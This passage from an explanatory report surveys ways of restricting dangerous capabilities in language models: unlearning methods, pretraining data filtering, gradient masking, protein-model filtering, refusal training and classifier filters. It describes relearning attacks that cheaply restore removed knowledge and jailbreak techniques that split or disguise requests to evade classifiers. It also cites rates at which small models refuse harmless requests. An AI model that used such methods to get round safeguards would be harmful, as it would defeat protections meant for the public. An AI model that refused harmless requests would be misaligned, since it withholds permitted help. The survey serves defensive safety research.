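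They began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949 and someone trained the same model there. If unlearning has really removed the date, the two models should have no systematic difference afterwards. In symbols, *Y* is the answer, *θ* the trained weights and *U(θ)* the weights after unlearning, and removal means that

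$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger used an approximation. They took facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They applied unlearning to all five groups, fine-tuned the model on four, and tested it on the fifth. Since the four groups don't reveal the answers to the fifth, a model that gets the fifth right must have retained those facts after unlearning.

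$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the fifth group}}$$

Both models get the same extra training before the test. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method tested, including RMU. This held for historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP with the overlapping questions removed. The dates could still be recovered even when RMU was made so strong that the model lost much of its general ability.

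The figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 64 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent means a score of 56 percent. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, so the model has still regained about 80 percent of its original advantage over guessing.

Unlearning was more effective in one experiment, where Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented people with random birthdays and then had it unlearn them. Two of the three methods had a recovery rate below 35 percent, though RMU's was still high. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may be easier for a later edit to remove. Tests on invented facts can therefore overstate how well a method removes knowledge learned in pretraining, such as virology.

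A failed attack also doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because each fact might be hidden in a different place in the model, and uncovering four groups of facts would then not help uncover the fifth. The test works only for separate facts, since nobody can split an ability such as writing code into five independent parts.

RMU is thus more like the truck governor than the weak engine. It blocks a capability that is still in the model, and removing the block takes much less effort than building the capability would. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to the middle of 2026 and reached much the same conclusion about the whole field. It found no family of methods that produces a model equivalent to one that never had the data.

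### Geography facts and Perl programs

Most of this evidence comes from older models and multiple-choice questions. Proud and Fram's experiments from November 2026 used newer open-weight models and also covered a practical skill. To avoid handling dangerous material, they removed harmless knowledge and skills, such as geography facts and the ability to program in Perl. Most of the work used Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with eight billion weights.

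Proud and Fram trained two copies of a model to refuse certain geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and asked the refusing models, yes or no, whether each was the capital. They chose the place for which "yes" was most probable relative to "no". When the right answer was on the list, the refusing models picked it 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.2 percent for the original model.

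This shows that the facts survived, but an attacker would have gained nothing from them in this case. Across all 159 questions, including those where the small model's list lacked the right answer, the refusing models answered 83.7 percent correctly, while the small model's most frequent suggestion was correct 85.2 percent of the time. The result would matter more for knowledge that no freely available small model has.

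RMU had the same weakness. After the deepest edits, the models were much worse at ranking the right place name as the best completion of a sentence, scoring between 47 and 60 percent. But they still identified the right name every time when asked for a yes or no on each candidate. All 24 versions of the edit that Proud and Fram tried on geography also exceeded the researchers' limit for collateral damage.

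Skills broke down in a different way. Proud and Fram tested the model's Perl by running the programs it wrote for 33 problems, with four attempts at each. At the start, 93.9 percent of the programs worked. Proud and Fram then applied RMU to all 36 layers at once. The share of working programs fell slowly for several hundred training steps, then dropped from 45.5 percent (60 of 132) to 11.4 percent (15 of 132) between steps 367 and 373.

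Such a cliff makes it hard to stop at the right moment. A developer wants to stop as soon as the target skill is destroyed, because the same edit also damages related skills. When Proud and Fram tried to stop five fresh runs in time, three damaged Bash, another programming language, beyond the limit before Perl had fallen far enough. They then added Bash to the material the model was supposed to retain and tried five more runs, but all five still damaged Bash beyond the limit first.

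The probability that the model assigns to correct Perl code proved an unreliable warning signal of lost Perl ability, though it is much easier to check than running programs. After the same drop in that probability, models edited with a method called RepNoise had lost 76 to 93 percent of their working Perl, while models edited with another method had lost only 8 to 15 percent.

Editing a single layer did less collateral damage. In all five runs, Proud and Fram could stop at a point where the model had lost more than half of its Perl performance while Python, Bash and general text stayed within their limits. When they edited more layers, they achieved this in at most two runs out of five. The five single-layer edits came closest in the project to selectively removing a skill, but fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in every case.

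Eight examples are too few to teach Perl, so the model must have kept most of the knowledge it needed, and the edit had blocked access to it.

### Edits that vanish when someone saves the model

Gentle edits have another problem, which comes from how computers store numbers. Training programs usually keep each weight in 32 bits. Developers commonly release models in a 16-bit format called bf16, which takes half the space but has room for only about two or three significant digits. Each weight moves to the nearest value that the format can express. A small change Δw to a stored weight w therefore disappears completely if

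$$|\Delta w| < \tfrac{1}{2}\,s(w)$$

where s(w) is the gap between neighbouring values in that range. Near 0.0123, the gap is about 0.00006. If unlearning moves a weight there by 0.00001, saving the model moves it straight back, while a change of 0.0001 survives. As a rule, changes smaller than 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the weight are lost.

A developer can measure successful unlearning during training, then release a model that lacks much of that effect. In Proud and Fram's early Perl runs, training made correct code less likely, as intended, but the drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies. A larger follow-up on removal was inconclusive, partly because one of the edits had hardly any effect to begin with.

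The same rounding can undo an attack. When Proud and Fram tried to restore Perl with eight examples and very small training steps, the 16-bit version lost 82 percent of what the attack had regained. But this is an unreliable defence, because an attacker can choose larger steps. With steps ten times larger, nearly all the recovered skill survived the rounding.

It would help if developers could find the weights behind a skill and edit only those. Proud and Fram tried four techniques for this, and none clearly beat ordinary edits. One lowered accuracy on facts about film directors from 90 percent to between 66 and 70 percent before it began to damage the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts. Ordinary RMU lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but nobody checked how much other knowledge it had damaged by then.

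Proud and Fram concluded that unlearning applied to a finished model can't be the only safeguard for an open-weight release. Their models had at most eight billion weights, and knowledge of geography and Perl may behave differently from weapons knowledge in a very large model. But Łucki's and Deeb's groups found the same failures in other models and subjects, so there's little reason to expect scale alone to fix them.

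### Methods designed to resist relearning

Since 2024, researchers have tried to build edits that survive fine-tuning. One of the best-known early attempts was Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues, which trains a model so that later fine-tuning on the forbidden subject has little effect. Łucki and colleagues say it stops some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others. According to Deeb and Roger, it fails against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. That is a serious gap, because this kind of fine-tuning needs the fewest computing resources. Deeb and Roger themselves attacked RepNoise, another method meant to resist fine-tuning. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much knowledge as they could get from the original model.

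Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for these failures, and a remedy. A model's activations vary a lot in a few directions, which many different texts share, and only slightly in all the others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the few strong directions. Those are also the ones that any further training on similar text quickly puts back. By a simplified analysis, the share of the change in direction *k* that an attacker reverses is roughly

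$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ_k² is how much the activations vary in that direction, *T* is the number of training steps in the attack and *c* is a constant. If an attack is long enough to reverse 95 percent of the change in a strong direction, it reverses only about 3 percent in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), ignores the strong directions and works on the weak ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure, in which the attacker trains on some of the facts and the test covers the others. These are the results for WMDP biology on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta:

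| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology after unlearning | WMDP biology after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

MLP Breaking is an older method that disrupts the output of parts of each layer. CIR, from 2025, removes the strong directions from each training update. The last row is a very good result, with the dangerous score near chance even after the attack and almost no loss of general knowledge. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, though. Adding MCU lowered the final score by another three points here and by nearly six on computer security, but adding it to plain RMU made hardly any difference on biology.

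These numbers are far better than any from 2024, and Xiao and colleagues found similar gains on two other models. However, they focused on relearning and left jailbreaks and the effects of lower precision for later work, though both have undone earlier methods. They also tested only separate facts, so the results don't show whether a skill like Perl would stay removed.

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from learning a forbidden subject. Fine-tuning sends a correction signal back through many small gates in the model. The method finds the gates that learning the subject would use and nearly closes them, so little of the signal gets through.

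After a fine-tuning attack, their version of Zephyr-7B scored 34.1 percent on WMDP biology, compared with 65.4 percent for the unprotected model. Plain RMU scored almost the same, 34.8 percent, after the same attack, even though Łucki and colleagues had brought an RMU version of that model back to 61.6 percent with ten examples. The newer test's attack consisted of 150 small updates and was evidently too weak to distinguish a strong defence from a poor one.

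A second test used facts about invented authors, with the defender preparing on some of the facts and the attacker training on others. Halfway through the attack on a model with one billion weights, the attacker's success rate was 12.4 percent with the defence and 16.3 percent without it. On the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, it was 92.9 percent with the defence and 90.9 percent without it. The defence helped the largest model only when the defender had prepared with exactly the facts that the attacker later used, which a developer could hardly arrange in practice.

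### Copying the behaviour into a new model

The other approach replaces the old weights, on the assumption that they will retain hidden knowledge. In distillation, a new model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies this to a teacher that has been through unlearning. The student starts from random weights, so it has no old knowledge to recover, and it should not learn what the teacher still knows but no longer shows in its answers.

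For each token, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for what comes next, by reducing

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where *p(w)* is the probability that the teacher gives to the token *w* and *q(w)* is the student's. *D* is zero when the two agree completely. If the teacher has become clueless about virology and spreads its probabilities evenly over the answers, the student learns to be equally clueless, and has nothing underneath.

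This made the removal much more robust against relearning, but the developer has to train a whole model from scratch. A variant called UNDO needs less compute. It adds random noise to the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damage by distillation. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more training to repair, so the developer can choose how much compute to spend on robustness.

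Editing three layers takes little compute, but in Łucki's tests, fine-tuning on ten examples undid nearly all of the unlearning. Distillation lasts longer because it rebuilds the model, which takes the extensive training that unlearning was supposed to avoid. A developer willing to do that much training might do better to leave the dangerous material out of the data from the start.

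## Filtering training data so that the capability does not form

If dangerous material never enters the training data, developers don't have to remove what the model learned from it later. Of the limits on AI models, data filtering comes closest to building a model that lacks the dangerous capability from the start. But developers have to choose what to leave out before the longest and most expensive stage of training, and the only way to fully correct the effects of a bad filter is to train the model again.

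### From web text to a filtered model

A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to check. Running a large language model over all of them would also cost too much. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a cheap screen followed by a more careful one. They wanted to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons, and their pipeline works like this:

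1. A program searches every document for terms such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled the list of terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Nearly 92 percent of documents pass this screen and go straight into the training data.
2. A classifier, in this case a small language model trained to sort text, reads the remaining documents and gives each one a probability of being hazardous.
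3. The developer drops every document that scores above a chosen threshold.
4. The developer trains a new model on the rest, starting from random weights.

Keyword searches are very quick, and the classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The main drawback of filtering is its mistakes.

Imagine a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous and 40,000 are harmless biology. The word search flags 90,000 documents, including 9,900 of the hazardous ones. The classifier then sorts those 90,000, and the final result is:

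| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 9,700 | 12,300 |
| Kept | 300 | 977,700 |

Researchers describe such a filter by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of dropped documents that were hazardous, here 9,700 out of 22,000, or 44 percent. Recall is the share of hazardous documents the filter caught, here 97 percent. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the same figures, 44 and 98 percent, for the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*.

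The 12,300 false positives are 1.2 percent of the harmless documents, but the harmless documents that a filter for hazardous biology removes are mostly about biology too. If all 12,300 were about biology, the model would lose 31 percent of the harmless biology documents in its training data.

The 300 false negatives matter because the same fact often appears in many places. Suppose a dangerous fact appears in 50 documents and the filter misses each with a probability of 3 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy gets through is

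$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78$$

A model may not learn a fact from one copy, but larger models tend to need fewer examples, so a larger model could learn more from the same filtered data. The developer could instead drop everything the word search flags, which would leave only 100 hazardous documents in the corpus but also remove 80,100 harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to drop too much data rather than too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, removing 8.4 percent of the main training data and 9.4 percent of the more specialised text used at the end of pretraining. A weaker filter used the classifier for the specialised text and dropped 5 percent of it.

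### How much the models failed to learn

Each *Deep Ignorance* model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained the unfiltered one until it scored about 50 percent on the biology questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. They then discovered that always choosing the longest answer would score 46 percent on these questions.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions of the test. The first was still multiple-choice but left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model was not shown the options together, and a program measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on the second version. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but still above chance. The researchers found no loss on general tests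 of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, got a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would give 25. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

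$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

Two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained after filtering. That advantage was small to begin with, so there was little hazardous knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues also chose a filtering threshold that caused no significant loss in general knowledge, science, prose, code or mathematics.

The researchers compared six kinds of classifier using the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model, which scored 0.94. When they filtered the data with the two combined, the trained model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than it had without filtering. They think this is probably because they had tested the classifiers on documents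 written by Claude, which differ from real web pages. A good F1 score on artificial documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work.

Filtering whole documents also wastes text, since a news story about farming may be discarded for one sentence about a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier to mark individual tokens. During training, the model either learns nothing from the marked tokens or receives a blank in their place. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

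At the largest model size, a model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was one-thirtieth. The model trained with blanked tokens scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects.

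Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They suspect, though nobody has tested this directly, that small models mostly learn grammar and other general patterns, which they can learn just as well from harmless text, while large models also learn specialist facts found only in the removed text.

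### What filtering leaves in place

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information given to it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about hazardous biology. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but very easy for anyone who had the abstract. When the researchers put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well.

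Adding circuit breaking, a later method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text, largely prevented this. It also made the filtered models more resistant to some other attacks. However, an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract got past every combination of safeguards tested.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. Someone who already has the right document may not need a model to answer a simple question about it. The model could be more useful for explaining the document or connecting it with others, but these questions did not test those uses. O'Brien and colleagues see this as an advantage for hosted models, because a provider could keep dual-use documents in a separate database and let the model consult them only for trusted users.

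Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on conduct. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, but little specific knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

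Rathi and Radford tested whether a model ignorant of a subject can learn to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in other refusals. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Token filtering and refusal training can therefore work together, at least for a subject as distinct as medicine.

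### Training the knowledge back in

To test durability, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, since ten harmless examples had been enough to restore most of what RMU had hidden.

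Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His claim goes further than the experiment supports. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such attack costs about $50. They also describe the 10,000 steps as the training needed to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present them as training that the models resisted.

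O'Brien and colleagues expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material. The WMDP material was expensive to assemble, and a collection of truly dangerous documents might be harder. But they did not measure how much material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about biological weapons to the training data. This had no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and better at guessing.

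Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a smaller advantage over unlearning when they trained medical knowledge back into their largest models. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as many as RMU when they blanked out the tokens, and three times as many when the model could see the tokens but did not learn to predict them. So the durability of filtering depends heavily on how thoroughly the developer does it.

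### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company reused a filter from its earlier model GPT-4o to remove harmful material, especially hazardous biology, from the pretraining data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets.

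Halving the biology data seems to have achieved very little. Wallace and colleagues compared the larger model with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests. This is unsurprising if the cuts were random, because when a developer drops half of all biology documents at random, a fact that appears in ten of them has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of disappearing.

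Before the release, Wallace and colleagues also attacked gpt-oss-120b as a skilled adversary with a computing budget of over a million dollars might. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers the trainer wants, to train the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests. They then trained one version on biology problems and web browsing, and another on computer-security exercises.

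The biology version improved a good deal, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It still scored below o3, a stronger OpenAI model of the time, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3. The security version hardly improved. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" level of risk, which in biology means meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The company also asked outside experts to review the method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

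This test helps in judging the danger of releasing that model in 2025, but hardly at all in judging how durable its filter is, because Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the documents that the filter had removed. They acknowledge that doing so might have made the model more capable, and an attacker who wanted the missing knowledge would probably start with those documents.

### Steering hazardous data into removable weights

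Filtering depends on labels, and the invented corpus showed how easily a few labelling mistakes can let a fact through. Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, developed selective gradient masking, which tolerates more of these mistakes. The model trains on all the data, but the hazardous knowledge collects in a small group of weights that the developer later deletes.

Before training, the developer sets aside a few weights in every layer. What happens next depends on the label of each text:

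- **Hazardous:** the model learns from the text, but only the set-aside weights change.
- **Harmless:** the set-aside weights are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- **Uncertain:** all the weights can change.

In outline, each training step changes the ordinary weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, m(x)\, \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where *L(x)* is the model's prediction error on text *x*, ∇ gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The mask *m(x)* is 0 for text labelled hazardous and 1 for everything else. After training, the developer sets all the set-aside weights to zero.

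The method can work even when some hazardous texts are unlabelled, because the set-aside weights soon specialise in the hazardous subject. When the model trains on an unlabelled text about that subject, those weights are already the most useful for predicting it, so they store most of what the model learns from the text.

Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled tokens. A filter with the same missing labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

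They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. They labelled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. For any given level of general performance, gradient masking removed more biology than either filter. It also kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed, but the model needed about 5 percent more computing to reach the same general ability.

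The team fine-tuned the models on biology again to see how long the removal would last:

| Method | Steps to regain the lost biology | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Gradient masking lasted seven times as long as RMU, but no longer than strict filtering. It handles bad labels better than filtering does and causes less damage to other capabilities. The model was tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well it predicted text.

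Roland and colleagues have since applied the idea to larger models, with a separate removable module for each of several subjects. In a test where half the training data had no labels, a model trained with their method predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, while a model trained on filtered data matched an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through. Their relearning test used only half a million tokens, so it is weak evidence of whether a determined attacker could restore what was removed.

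### Viral proteins

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters, and so picks up patterns that help predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation. Researchers use these models to design medicines, but someone could also use them to help design a dangerous virus. Developers usually release the models with open weights, and their usual safeguard is to leave data about viruses out of the training data.

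The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on public protein data. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8 percent of the entries. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11 percent of the entries, but had nearly two-thirds as much effect as the strictest one on the model with 650 million weights.

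Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. The gap grew with model size. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations. Models trained without viruses improved 36 percent as much on viral proteins and 99 percent as much on other proteins.

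Most of the loss was in the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Mutation predictions hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had the most knowledge to remove there. A filter's average effect can therefore hide that it barely changes predictions for a particular virus.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. At every size, the models caught up with the unfiltered ones. For the largest, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The cost in dollars is

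$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{u \times s \times 3600} \times h$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *s* the chip's top speed in operations per second, *u* the share of that speed it achieves in practice and *h* its hourly price. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 34 percent of that speed and $4 an hour, 24 exaFLOPs take about 20 hours and cost just under $80.

An attacker might not need viral data to recover part of the capability. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63 percent of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. But it remained well behind an unfiltered model given the same extra training.

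Scale AI also reports, from research with Princeton and other partners, that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models such as Evo 2, a DNA model, and that common techniques can recover it.

### Why the two verdicts differ

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering a tamper-resistant safeguard, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable. Their measurements differ less than their conclusions do. The attack on the language model takes about 13 exaFLOPs, based on the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token.

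| | Language model | Largest protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | 315 billion |
| Tokens in the attack | 305 million | Up to 1.4 billion |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.06% | Up to 0.4% |
| Computing for the attack | About 13 exaFLOPs | 14–24 exaFLOPs |
| Cost of computing | About $50 | $47–79 |

If anything, the protein model held up for longer. Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of comparison. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with unlearning, which usually fails within a few hundred steps, and filtering does very well by that standard. Maiwald and colleagues considered what an attacker could afford, and almost anyone could afford the $80 needed.

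Access to data is probably the most important real difference. Public databases already contain most of the relevant viral proteins, so Maiwald and colleagues could reasonably leave out the cost of collecting them. Hazardous text may be harder to find and sort. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that a good collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars, the data would cost hundreds of times more than the computing. That figure is still conjecture, and published papers on the subject may be enough.

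The protein results give little support to another possible explanation, that proteins are easier to relearn because related sequences resemble each other, whereas knowing one historical date doesn't help in recalling another. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some viruses, the damage mostly stayed within those families, so the models had not learned much about one family from the others.

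It is also unclear whether filtering will be harder to undo in larger models. The cost of recovering the filtered capability rose three- to sixfold between the protein models with 650 million and 3 billion weights. If it kept rising in proportion to size, undoing the filter on a model with 300 billion weights would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. But Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover. The results may differ because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

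Even at $8,000, relearning would cost far less than building the model. Training gpt-oss-120b took OpenAI 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost over $8 million at the same hourly price. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing subject, but this is cheap because the model has already learned the language and most of the surrounding science. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models, or to the data an attacker would need to teach them.

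## Leaving the capability in: refusals, filters and vetted access

The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights, so it can leave a dangerous capability in the model and restrict its use. Providers usually do this with several layers of protection, which rely on different information:

| Layer | What it works from | What it can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation | Decline a request | Refusals of harmless requests, but almost no extra computing |
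| Classifiers | The request, the answer and sometimes the model's internal activity | Stop an answer or send the request to a weaker model | Blocks on harmless requests, and extra computing for every exchange |
| Vetted access | The user's identity, employer and stated work | Loosen the classifiers for approved users | Paperwork, delay, and legitimate users who don't qualify |

### Training a model to refuse

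Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, because the tendency to refuse is stored in the weights. But it is imprecise. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight models with about seven billion weights each. Mistral refused 67 percent of the risky computer-security requests and 42 percent of the harmless requests. Qwen refused 93 percent of the risky requests and 51.5 percent of the harmless ones.

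The harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Ordinary users would therefore see far fewer refusals. Still, the results suggest these small models relied heavily on the wording of a request.

A jailbreak takes advantage of this by putting a forbidden request in a form that the model will answer. In tests that Anthropic describes, jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against a Claude model that had only its built-in safety training. Refusal training works much better against someone who asks directly.

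### Filters that check the conversation

In 2025 Anthropic added a second layer, called Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial conversations, then used those conversations to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers.

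These filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also increased the computing needed by 23.7 percent and made the model refuse another 0.38 percent of harmless requests. Anthropic then paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a subject, and they found one.

The main weakness was that each classifier checked only the request or only the answer. Attackers could break a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer, so that neither looked dangerous on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer as the model writes it, together with the request.

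Getting past a filter in this way makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent correctly, but only 49 percent with one disguise and 32.3 percent with the other. Guessing would score 25 percent. The researchers warned that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

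They then paid people to attack several versions of the system. Testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of them in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Attacks per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 100) |
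|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | About 67 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 100 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | About 19 |
| Final version, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | Under 3 |

The reduction in computation is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. If the final version were no more secure than the oldest one, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, but about 12 percent of the time they would find one or none by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests.

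Another measure of durability is how long testers took to break each system. They found four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one such attack against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers found none for the final version in more than 1,700 hours, which is good evidence that it would withstand an amateur and weaker evidence that it would withstand a well-funded team.

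### Making the filter cheap

Running a large classifier on every conversation is wasteful when nearly all of them are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues put a small classifier first and sent only suspicious exchanges to the large one. The average cost per exchange is

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

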